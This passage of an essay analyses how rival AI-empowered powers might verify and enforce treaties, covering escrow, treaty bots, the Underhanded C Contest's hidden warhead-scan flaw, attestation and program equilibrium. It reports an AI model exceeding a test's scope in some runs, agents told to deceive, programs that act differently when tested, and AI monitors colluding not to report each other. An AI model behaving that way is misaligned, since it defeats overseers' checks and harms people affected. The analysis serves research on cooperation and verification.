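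Some strengths disappear once an opponent knows about them. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan knew how much its army had improved, and its spies had accurately reported Russian weaknesses. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But as Fearon explains, showing the Russians why they might lose would have made them less likely to lose. An AI inspector could have certified the odds without revealing the war plan, but even that might have given away too much. Russian generals who learned that they had only an even chance would have looked for what they had missed and sent reinforcements.

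Disclosure can also hurt the party that discloses. Suppose the utilitarians think there is a three-quarters chance that the monument-builders are strong. The utilitarians then offer seven galaxies to be safe, weak monument-builders accept too, and there is no war. If an inspection becomes available, weak monument-builders can no longer hide their weakness, so they get only three. The inspection saves no galaxies, since there was already no war, and the monument-builders' average share falls from seven to six. They therefore have good reason to obstruct the technology before they know how strong they will be. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) reaches a similar result for parties whose secrets protect them from someone who would otherwise take all the gains. In some equilibria, these parties are worse off than if they had no way to prove anything.

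It is harder to judge whether advanced AI will favour transparency or deception, because both inspection and forgery will improve. An honest party can help the inspector, for example by designing its systems from the start so that others can examine them. But a dishonest party can choose what to show. It might hand over a copy of an AI it doesn't use, or an AI it has trained to believe something false, whose mind would then look perfectly honest. Some claims are also easier to prove than others. A government can prove that it has at least a hundred warships by showing them, but it can't easily prove that it has no others. AI therefore seems more likely to stop parties from exaggerating their strength than from concealing it. That would be enough for the war over ten galaxies, where strong monument-builders want the utilitarians to know how strong they are, but not for a treaty that limits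 warships.

It is harder to verify how much a party values something than how many warships it has. An inspector who examines the homesteaders' delegate might find an instruction to pay no more than ten galaxies for the Milky Way. The instruction is evidence of what the homesteaders told the delegate, but it doesn't prove what the Milky Way is worth to them, because they would write the same instruction if they were bluffing. Hidden values are less of a problem when the dispute is about war. Fey and Ramsay show that if both sides know the odds of winning, dividing the stakes according to those odds works even if neither knows how much the other minds fighting. That solution isn't available in trade, where hidden values are the problem the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem addresses.

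Parties can also prepare for inspection. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies someone who privately chooses which tests to run and then which results to show. A government could simulate a battle fifty times in secret and publish the three it won. The other side should expect this and discount the evidence, which also makes honest evidence less useful. The inspector could choose the tests instead, but a government that guessed them would train for them.

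After an inspection, the utilitarians may know where the monument-builders' weak point is. The monument-builders let them in only because they promised not to attack it. Conditional disclosure therefore solves the problem of hidden information only for parties that can already make binding promises.

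## Promises that can be checked and enforced

The monument-builders might open their army to inspectors if they believed the utilitarians' promise not to attack any weak point the inspection revealed. A credible commitment is a promise others have good reason to believe, because whoever made it can't break it or would lose too much by breaking it. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea central to the study of bargaining and observed that people can gain from being able to bind themselves. In one of his examples, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but would have no reason to keep quiet once free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked.

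### Why a fair split can lead to war

Assadi's two states face the same difficulty, since the stronger one can make new demands after a 60–40 split. The monument-builders and the utilitarians also face it in their dispute over ten galaxies. War is worth five galaxies to the monument-builders and three to the utilitarians, so both would prefer a split that gives the monument-builders six and the utilitarians four.

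But the monument-builders could use their six galaxies to build a fleet that raises their chance of winning from 60 to 80 percent. War would then be worth only one galaxy to the utilitarians, so the monument-builders could demand nine and the utilitarians would give in. If the utilitarians foresee this, they will fight now for an expected three galaxies rather than wait and be left with one.

Both sides do worse than they would under the split. The monument-builders would gain by binding themselves not to demand more, since they expect six galaxies from a lasting treaty and five from war. The political scientist Robert Powell argued that this logic explains many wars. When power is about to shift quickly, the rising side can't bind itself not to use its future strength, so the declining side attacks while it still can.

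### Deposits and automatic contracts

A treaty over the ten galaxies has to remove a temptation to cheat that is worth three of them. One way is to have the monument-builders place something valuable in escrow with a third party, and lose it if they break the treaty. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and collaborators that countries signing environmental treaties pay large sums into escrow in advance, because a country that breaks a treaty may refuse to pay a penalty afterwards. Assadi thinks peace treaties could work the same way.

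The utilitarians would certainly notice a demand for three more galaxies, so a deposit worth slightly more than three would deter it. Violations that can be kept secret require larger deposits. Suppose the treaty bans the fleet, the utilitarians have a 50% chance of discovering one, and the fleet would win three galaxies whether or not they discovered it. The monument-builders would then lose their deposit only half the time, so it would have to be worth more than six galaxies, and six is all they got from the treaty.

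The custodian could also cheat, by stealing the deposit or taking a bribe to return it. So could the utilitarians, who might fake a violation if they stood to receive the money. Sending forfeited deposits to someone else would remove that motive, and regular public audits would show whether the deposit was still there. It is harder to find a custodian whom the monument-builders can't rob once they have their fleet.

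A self-executing contract replaces the custodian with a program that many computers run in parallel, so that no single operator can withhold a payment. Assadi notes that such cryptographic escrow services already exist, though their users are mostly criminals, such as ransomware gangs. Both sides can read the code and watch every payment. But the program relies on reports about the outside world, and whoever supplies them can lie. If someone falsely reported that there was no fleet, the utilitarians would find out only by looking for themselves, perhaps after the program had returned the deposit. Requiring several independent reports and a waiting period would help. Even then, the contract can pay out only what it already holds, and it can't stop a fleet.

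### Treaty bots and the fake warheads

Two rivals might jointly design robots that enforce an agreement on their own, with each side checking the other's work for hidden flaws. Assadi takes this idea of "treaty bots" from Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. He doubts that it is safe, citing evidence from a programming contest.

The Underhanded C Contest rewards innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. In 2015 its organiser, Scott Craver, set a problem in which two countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads in front of inspectors. A scan of a warhead's gamma rays would show that it is real, but would also reveal secrets of its design. The countries therefore build a detector that compares the scan with one from a known warhead and reports only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write the comparison so that it worked properly unless the country being inspected arranged some special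 condition that made it accept a fake.

Craver's *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016) reports more than forty entries, some of which required tampering with the computer. In one, the host had to change the clock so that a scan seemed to end before it began. Inspection experts told the judges that such tampering couldn't be ruled out, since the host might have custody of the machine.

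The winner, Linus Åkesson, needed no tampering. His 66-line program, published in full in *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016), stores each reading as an eight-byte number in one part. Because two definitions share a name, another part treats the same data as four-byte numbers. As a result, the comparison covers only the first half of the scan and compresses the readings so much that 10 and 1,000 look similar. A cheating country could replace most of the plutonium with a material that radiates only in the second half of the scan. The total radiation would look normal, and the detector would not compare the half of the scan that reveals the fake.

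If the inspectors had found the flaw, the host could have called it an honest mistake, and the contest gave extra points for flaws that could be excused this way. A treaty partner who discovers such a bug therefore doesn't know whether to punish anyone.

The contest tested whether a trick hidden in code could get past an ordinary reading, and a rival with years to study 66 lines might well find it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* explains that inspectors can gain confidence in hardware by choosing devices at random or taking them apart, but experts had reached no consensus on how to develop trusted software. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a working prototype of such a detector, built on a common single-board computer with fewer components between the sensor and the result. Simpler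 equipment leaves fewer places to hide something, though it would still run whatever code the two sides had approved.

### Binding an AI agent

A party could instead hand its decisions to an AI successor, publish the successor's instructions and let the other side audit them. The assumption that AI does what its owner wants then becomes a problem, because an AI that always obeys the monument-builders will keep the treaty only until they tell it to stop. For their promise to be credible, the AI must refuse orders to break the treaty, and the monument-builders must be unable to retrain it, replace it or secretly run a second one. Auditors could search for hidden overrides and compare the AI's conduct with its instructions, but they might not discover a violation until it had begun.

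Readable instructions are also of little use if the AI departs from them. In a security test, the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the usual safeguards against hacking, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. A treaty partner would still want to know how the AI behaves without its safeguards, because its owner could turn them off.

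The auditors must also know that the AI they examined is the one in charge. Some chips can sign a digital fingerprint of the program they have loaded, using a secret key sealed inside by the manufacturer. The other side can check the signature remotely. But a manufacturer who kept a copy of the key could forge signatures, and so could an owner who extracted it from the chip. The other side couldn't tell these forgeries from real signatures, so it would need to inspect the chips for tampering and trust the manufacturer.

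A cryptographic proof can do the same job without relying on the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a specific model and then prove that this model produced each answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. That might be acceptable for a treaty bot's rare decision to fire, but hardly for everything a rival's AI systems do. Neither the proof nor the signed fingerprint rules out that the owner is running another model on undeclared computers.

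### What anyone can certify in 2026

Ordinary programs are becoming easier to check. In formal verification, someone states exactly what a program must do and proves that it does so for every possible input, and a small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. This used to take so much skilled work that people did it for very little software. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs that run to millions of lines, so a proof about 66 lines of inspection code should soon take little skilled work. Most of the huge proofs are in mathematics, though, where it is usually clearer what to prove than it is for software.

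Assadi reports Lennart Heim's comment that Åkesson's trick might not have worked in a language that allows formal verification, but that two sides writing software together could still misinterpret what they wrote. For example, Åkesson's program compares only the shapes of the two scans, so a warhead with a tenth of the plutonium could match perfectly if its scan had the same shape at a tenth of the height. Åkesson added a separate check on the total radiation. If the two sides forgot to require that check, they could prove their program correct and it would still accept nearly empty warheads.

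Nobody has a comparable method for large neural networks. Developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents will always behave as intended, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). They can only argue about probabilities. In its *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models' behaviour is "very unlikely". Among the report's limitations, it lists that the models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

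METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, though their review was fairly brief and relied only on the report itself. This is still a problem for treaty bots, which would have to be much more capable than these models and so couldn't be considered safe because of limited abilities.

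A later METR study had much deeper access but faced the same secrecy problem as the warhead inspectors. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping competitors. Readers can see which kinds of evidence are missing, but otherwise have to trust METR's judgement. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which a bare "yes" or "no" would have concealed.

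### When the mathematics fails

Automatic contracts, signed fingerprints and remote orders to a treaty bot depend on cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

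The encryption flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", so any contract that relied on the affected methods was breakable from the day the parties signed it. The companies are withholding their methods and, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), haven't said whether the flaws affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. A less scrupulous discoverer could have told nobody, forged the signatures that release a deposit, and let the victims assume that someone had stolen a key.

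Some methods avoid this risk. Two parties who have exchanged enough secret random numbers can authenticate their messages so that no amount of computing power helps a forger. But since both hold the same numbers, either could have written any given message, so a third party can't tell who broke the contract. Otherwise, a long-lived contract needs a way to replace its cryptography. Whoever has the power to replace it could abuse that power, and if nobody has it, the contract lasts only until someone breaks the code. (A later section discusses the opposite danger, that agreements last too long.)

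### How iron-clad a contract has to be

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that superintelligence will make contracts iron-clad, but many deals are worth signing without that guarantee. In the dispute over ten galaxies, the utilitarians get four if the treaty holds, one if it fails and an expected three from war. They should sign if they think the treaty has at least a two-thirds chance of holding.

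But that chance has to cover the whole life of the treaty. If the enforcement has a 1 percent chance of failing each century, the chance that it still holds drops below two-thirds after about 4,000 years. For the treaty to have a two-thirds chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about one in 25,000 per century. I don't see how anyone could establish a risk that low for a neural network with 2026 methods, or for a cryptographic method that may have undiscovered weaknesses.

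Parties can also arrange deals to depend less on promises. If two groups swap twenty galaxies each, one at a time, a cheat gains only one before the other side stops. This doesn't help the homesteaders, who want a single galaxy that they can't receive in instalments.

Superintelligence might replace today's neural networks with systems that are easier to verify. Assadi mentions that advanced AI systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent, since this would help them coordinate. They might then even cooperate by reading one another's code, without an outside enforcer. Nobody has shown that such systems would be as capable as opaque ones. A party that gave up some strength to become readable would need its rivals to do the same, and their promise to do so would also have to be checked.

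Promises look easiest to enforce in contracts that transfer assets already in escrow when an easily observed event occurs. A ban on dangerous weapons looks hardest to enforce, because one secret laboratory can defeat it and a forfeited deposit can't compensate the people the weapon has killed.

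## Programs that cooperate by reading each other

Rivals with no outside enforcer could hand a decision to programs that read one another before they act. Suppose two powers must decide at the same moment whether to arm or disarm, and they decide only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. A power gets 3 points if it arms alone, 2 if both disarm, 1 if both arm and 0 if it disarms alone. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma, with disarming as "cooperating" and arming as "defecting". Whatever the other side does, a power that defects gains 1 point and its rival loses 2. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 2 by cooperating.

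Suppose each power submits a program that reads the other power's program and then cooperates or defects on its owner's behalf. A set of such programs is a program equilibrium if no player gains by submitting a different one. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) bases this idea on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that others can read and compare. The powers would have to check, through signed fingerprints or inspections, that the program each one shows is the one that decides.

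### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest such program cooperates if the other program matches it character for character, and defects otherwise. If both powers submit it, each gets 2. A power that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces descriptions of this program back to 1984.

The copy program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one side adds a comment, which doesn't change how its program behaves, the other side's program will defect. This is less of a problem for two powers that can talk beforehand and agree on a text. But they would need each other's consent for every later correction, and a third power could join only by adopting the text exactly.

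### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program, here called the sceptical program, that cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its rules of proof never prove anything false, no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

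Two sceptical programs cooperate when they meet, even though each will do so only if it can prove that the other will. What the first can prove about the second depends on what the second can prove about the first, and so on. They cooperate because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

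If the statement "both programs will cooperate" had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. We can prove this if-then claim from the two programs' code. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the statement itself has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate. The argument works because finding the proof makes the programs cooperate. It doesn't work for defection, because neither program searches for a proof that the other will defect.

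Sceptical programs can cooperate without being exact copies, even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages or gave them somewhat different rules of proof. They also cooperate with programs that cooperate with everybody. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, and their improved version defects against such programs, so a power that cooperated unconditionally would do badly against it.

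A real program can't search forever. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) accounts for this by reducing a program's payoff the longer it runs. The 2016 paper on Löb's theorem instead caps the length of the proofs that programs may consider, and shows that cooperation survives if the cap is high enough. But a program still has to find the proof, and one that tries every string in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Its owners could have it try a known proof first, but only if they had foreseen what kind of program it would meet.

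### Cooperating by simulation

A program could also run the other program to find out what it will do. If both do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever reaches a decision. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε (epsilon). Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

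When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates without running another simulation. The program that simulated it copies this choice, as does each program further up the chain, so both sides always cooperate.

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose that one power submits some other program, which cooperates with probability p. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs above, a power gets 1 point if it defects, plus 2 points if the other side cooperates. The first power's average score is therefore

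(1 − p) + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below 1/2, the score rises with p, so the power does best by always cooperating. This gives it 2 points, the same as submitting Oesterheld's program. If ε is above 1/2, always defecting is better.

A smaller ε deters defection more strongly but requires more computing, because each side runs 1/ε programs on average, counting its own. If ε is 0.01, each side runs about a hundred programs, and a power that always defects gets 1.02 points. If ε is 0.4, each side runs only two or three, but a defector gets 1.8 points. That is only 0.2 less than it would get from mutual cooperation, so the loss does little to deter it.

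The method also fails if a program can tell when it is being simulated, because it could then cooperate in every simulation and defect when the choice is real. Oesterheld's model rules this out, because a simulated program receives the same inputs as a real one.

A different problem arises with three programs, because each would have to simulate both of the others, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Each simulation would then start 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2, so the process might never end. Simulating one opponent at random stops the growth, but if the first program sees the second defect, it can't tell whether the second defected unprovoked or was punishing the third.

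Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list fixes how many rounds of imagined history to run, and each simulated program gets a shortened list, which puts it at an earlier round. Every program can then review the same history and see who defected first. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain every deal that program equilibrium allows.

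Programs can cooperate even when their owners choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows this for the sceptical program and Oesterheld's. If there were a proof that both would cooperate, the sceptical program would find it and cooperate, and Oesterheld's program would copy that choice. Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists.

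### Almost any deal can be an equilibrium

Mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes that such programs can sustain. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem. With two players, program equilibria can produce any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their strategies separately, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that guaranteed minimum is 1, since a player who defects always gets at least 1.

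Suppose the first power submits a program that defects 49 percent of the time if the second power's program matches a particular text, and always defects otherwise. The second power submits that text, a program that always cooperates with the first power's program and defects against any other. On average, the first power gets 2.49 points and the second gets 1.02. Neither power can gain by switching programs, because the other's program would then always defect, leaving the one that switched with at most 1 point. This pair of programs is therefore an equilibrium. The reverse, in which the second power gets 2.49, is also an equilibrium, and so is a pair of programs that always defect.

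In the dispute between the monument-builders and the utilitarians over ten galaxies, programs that read each other could likewise enforce any split that both sides prefer to war, which means any split that gives the monument-builders five to seven galaxies. Barasz and colleagues concede that in games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs like theirs only replace the original problem with a bargaining problem. Such programs can enforce a deal but don't help the parties choose one, and each side will want to be first to publish the program that favours it.

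### Where intuition fails

Even very short programs interact in ways that are surprisingly hard to predict. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares the sceptical program, which defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, with a trusting one, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. If both programs can search through long enough proofs, two sceptical programs cooperate with each other and two trusting ones defect, even though the trusting program looks more likely to get along with its own copy.

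Löb's theorem again explains the result, because a proof that both trusting programs will defect would make them defect. When about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty were given a description of the sceptical program, some 95 percent guessed that two copies would defect. Most of them expected the proof search to run out while following the chain of "it proves that I prove that it proves".

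The outcome also depends on how long a proof the program can search for. Against a program that always defects, a trusting program limited to ten characters of proof can't prove that its opponent will defect, so it cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues advise human institutions to adopt the sceptical rule before they become transparent to each other. Two governments, for example, may be at peace only because neither understands the other well enough to be sure of an attack. If they open their files to each other, each may become confident that the other will attack, and that expectation can start a war. Two institutions that already follow the rule might need only to inspect each other and sign a statement that both will cooperate. The statement would include no means of enforcement, but each side would act on it because it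 knew the other would.

Barasz and colleagues don't think their theorems apply straightforwardly to governments or companies. Unlike a program, a government has no fixed text that determines what it will do, and a new leader can quickly change its rules.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when a sceptical program meets a trusting one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answer this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They show that swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof yields another valid proof of the same length. Since the two programs are mirror images, they must make opposite choices. The sceptical program never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the trusting program cooperates, and they score 3 and 0 respectively.

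Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier paper by Critch and colleagues, which described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". Critch and colleagues said this program would cooperate with one that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against everyone. In logic, "if I cooperate, the other will defect" is automatically true if the program doesn't cooperate, so the program will defect if it can prove that it will defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

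Since even specialists make such mistakes, a computer checked every step in the proof language Lean. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. The work settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve short programs. The nine still open depend on whether one program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's search will fail. Running the searches would take far too long, so the only way to work out what the programs would do was to prove theorems about them.

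### Language models as authors and readers

Language models can write programs and read other people's, so researchers no longer have to rely on theory alone. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing how well models understand strategic code, using 239 programs that people had written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each program, a model had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84 percent of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

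A model that reads the other side's program can make cooperation worthwhile even if it sometimes misjudges the program. Suppose it cooperates only if it expects cooperation, and is right 88 percent of the time about cooperators and defectors alike. With the payoffs used above, a program that cooperates gets 1.76 points on average and one that defects gets 1.24. But the 88 percent figure comes from programs that nobody designed to mislead the model. A hostile power would write code that looked cooperative, as Åkesson did for the warhead detector.

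In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for two games over ten stages. At each stage an agent could see its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times. The deceptive agents moderately exploited the cooperative ones but gained no large advantage.

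The researchers then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types multiply. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over the population, depending on the starting mix. In the other game, where players on a grid could take coins at a rival's expense, the pure score-maximisers took over.

These games are weak evidence about program equilibrium, because each lasted ten rounds. In a repeated game, a program can reward and punish its partner without reading any code, and the agents learned to do this. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage, and much less later. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they increasingly used simple rules that copied the opponent's last move. The experiment did not test whether reading code can hold two powers to a decision they make only once.

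### How much the parties must be able to see

Duclaux and colleagues studied single decisions by eight short formal programs rather than language models. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player lost 1. When the programs could read each other completely, some equilibria had full cooperation, some had none, and one was in between. In a simulated population where programs that scored above average became more common, every run ended in full cooperation.

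In the next version, each program received a list of programs it might be facing, with a probability for each, instead of the other program's code. It cooperated if the programs it would cooperate with when certain of their identity had a total probability that reached a threshold, which was higher for more cautious programs. Transparency was the share of the uncertainty about the other program that the list removed.

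When programs required 80 percent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 percent confidence needed a transparency of 0.14, or 0.07 if the clues came from the text of the code rather than its behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about searches whose outcome nobody has proved. But the abrupt change means that a small loss of transparency could end cooperation.

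A theorem in the same paper shows that partial transparency achieves nothing if each side can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but makes a different choice. The only stable outcomes (leaving aside randomised choices) are then those of the original game, so both powers arm. For example, a power may know only how its rival's AI behaved in a set of tests. If the AI can tell the tests from the real decision, its good behaviour in the tests is no evidence of how it will make that decision.

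### Whether trained networks can use these methods

A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, so reading the code that runs it reveals little about what it will do. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain that another agent can hardly make sense of these numbers, and that different sets of them can represent the same behaviour. An exact copy is easy to recognise, but two networks that behave alike may share no numbers. Proofs are even less promising, since Cooper and colleagues think it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do.

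One way around this is to have the network write a short, readable program that makes the decision. Lin and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise such a program in response to another player's code, with scores and software tests as feedback. The method solved several standard coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid. The players in such tasks mostly want the same thing, so these results don't show that the method would work between rivals.

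A power could use this approach for a decision as narrow as "transfer the galaxy or don't". Writing a short program to determine whether a rival's new shipyard broke a treaty would be much harder. If the program relied on the power's network for that judgement, the rival would again depend on something it couldn't read. The network might also act outside the program, for instance by building weapons that no program had authorised.

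Simulation suits networks better, because one can run a network without understanding it. But a power that let a rival run its AI would give the rival a copy of its most valuable system, which the rival could then question about other matters. The two powers could avoid this by running both networks on a jointly built machine that, like the AI inspector, reported only its result. They would then have to keep the networks from detecting that they were running on it.

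In the 2022 paper on similarity, each player learns only how similar the other is to itself, and under some conditions this is enough for cooperation. Two powers that bought the same model would score very high on such a measure. But they would probably give it different instructions, and one line telling it to defect might hardly change the score. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier experiment in which trained agents that could see each other's strategies did not settle on cooperation. Transparency may therefore not be enough unless somebody designs the agents to use it.

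### When the cooperation is against someone else

If the two players are companies, "cooperating" may mean keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Or suppose the homesteaders auction a galaxy that the utilitarians and the monument-builders each value at 10 units of energy. Competition would push the price close to 10. But each bidder could submit a program that bids 1 if it can prove that the other will also bid 1, and otherwise bids up to 10. Both programs would then bid 1, even if the bidders had never exchanged a message, and a coin toss would decide the winner. Each bidder would gain 4.5 units on average, and the homesteaders would lose about 9.

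If the homesteaders could read the programs too, they could refuse to sell. The danger is greatest when the programs can read each other but nobody else can read them. It also grows if a group decides by majority. Barasz and colleagues mention three programs that must divide a prize and lose it unless a majority accepts the split. Two of them can agree to share everything and leave the third with nothing.

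Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with collusion in which AIs no longer serve their owners. Some safety methods rely on one AI to check another and report misconduct. If both AIs would rather escape scrutiny, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means not reporting each other. Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency made this cooperation easier to sustain, so they suggest that designers control how much such systems can learn about one another.

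This advice conflicts with what rival powers need for their treaties. An auctioneer can require sealed bids from programs that know nothing about one another, but the powers may already have opened their AI systems to each other to agree on disarmament. Each can then predict how the other will bid.

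## Incompatible demands and the race to commit first

Even if programs can enforce any split that both sides prefer to war, the sides still have to agree on one. The monument-builders want seven of the ten disputed galaxies, and the utilitarians want them to get five. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem, which *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines by the agreements the parties could reach and the disagreement point, which is the outcome if they reach none. If each side holds out for its preferred terms, they can end up in the war that both wanted to avoid.

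### Two rules for a fair split

Nash's rule picks the deal with the largest product of gains. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another in 1975. Under their rule, each side works out the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept, and they choose the best deal that gives each side the same fraction of its maximum.

Suppose the homesteaders and the utilitarians must divide twelve unclaimed galaxies, and neither gets any without a deal. The utilitarians value all twelve equally. The homesteaders value each galaxy equally up to six and have no use for more. If the homesteaders get g galaxies, up to six, the utilitarians get 12 − g. Nash's rule maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, g(12 − g), so each side gets six galaxies. The homesteaders then have everything they want and the utilitarians have half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of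 the most it could gain, so g/6 must equal (12 − g)/12. The homesteaders then get four galaxies and the utilitarians eight, which is two-thirds of the maximum for each.

Changing the circumstances changes the split. The table lists the homesteaders' galaxies first.

| Circumstances | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 6 and 6 | 4 and 8 |
| Without a deal, the utilitarians would get six | 3 and 9 | 3 and 9 |
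| The homesteaders pretend to want all twelve | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| The utilitarians can use only nine | 6 and 6 | 4.8 and 7.2 |
| Homesteads need empty galaxies around them | 3 and 8 | 3.4 and 6.9 |

Both rules depend on the disagreement point. If the utilitarians could seize six galaxies without a deal, the two sides would bargain only over the other six, and either rule would give each side three of those. A party can therefore increase its "fair" share by arming itself before the talks.

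Neither rule compares one party's satisfaction with the other's. Four galaxies are worth two-thirds as much as six to the homesteaders if they are indifferent between getting four for certain and a two-thirds chance of six. Maximising the two sides' total satisfaction would require a common unit, but under these rules it makes no difference whether the utilitarians count galaxies or happy lives. Both rules still need each party to report its own valuations accurately. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the homesteaders gain two galaxies by pretending they could use all twelve.

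The last two rows show how the rules differ. Nash's rule follows the principle that removing options nobody would have chosen should change nothing. If the utilitarians can use only nine galaxies, the even split stands under Nash's rule, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky split moves towards the homesteaders. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced that principle with the principle that better options should leave nobody worse off. Suppose that three homesteads leave the utilitarians eight galaxies and six leave them none, because homesteads need empty space around them. Nash's rule picks three homesteads and eight galaxies. If new technology makes the empty space unnecessary, Nash's rule picks six of each, so the utilitarians lose two galaxies, whereas both sides gain under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

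Two parties can therefore disagree sincerely about what is fair. Homesteaders who believe in Nash's rule will ask for six galaxies and utilitarians who believe in the other rule will ask for eight, a total of fourteen when there are only twelve. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when simple AI agents meet after training separately. In games with one obviously cooperative outcome, they usually cooperated. In games with several defensible outcomes, they did a little worse if they had learned the same standard of fairness and much worse if they had learned different ones. In one game, some agents punished others for following a different standard, as if they had cheated.

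The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable standards and let it switch when it noticed its partner following a different one. Coordination failed only if the two sets had no standard in common. However, an agent that accepted two standards followed whichever one its less flexible partner insisted on.

### The demand game

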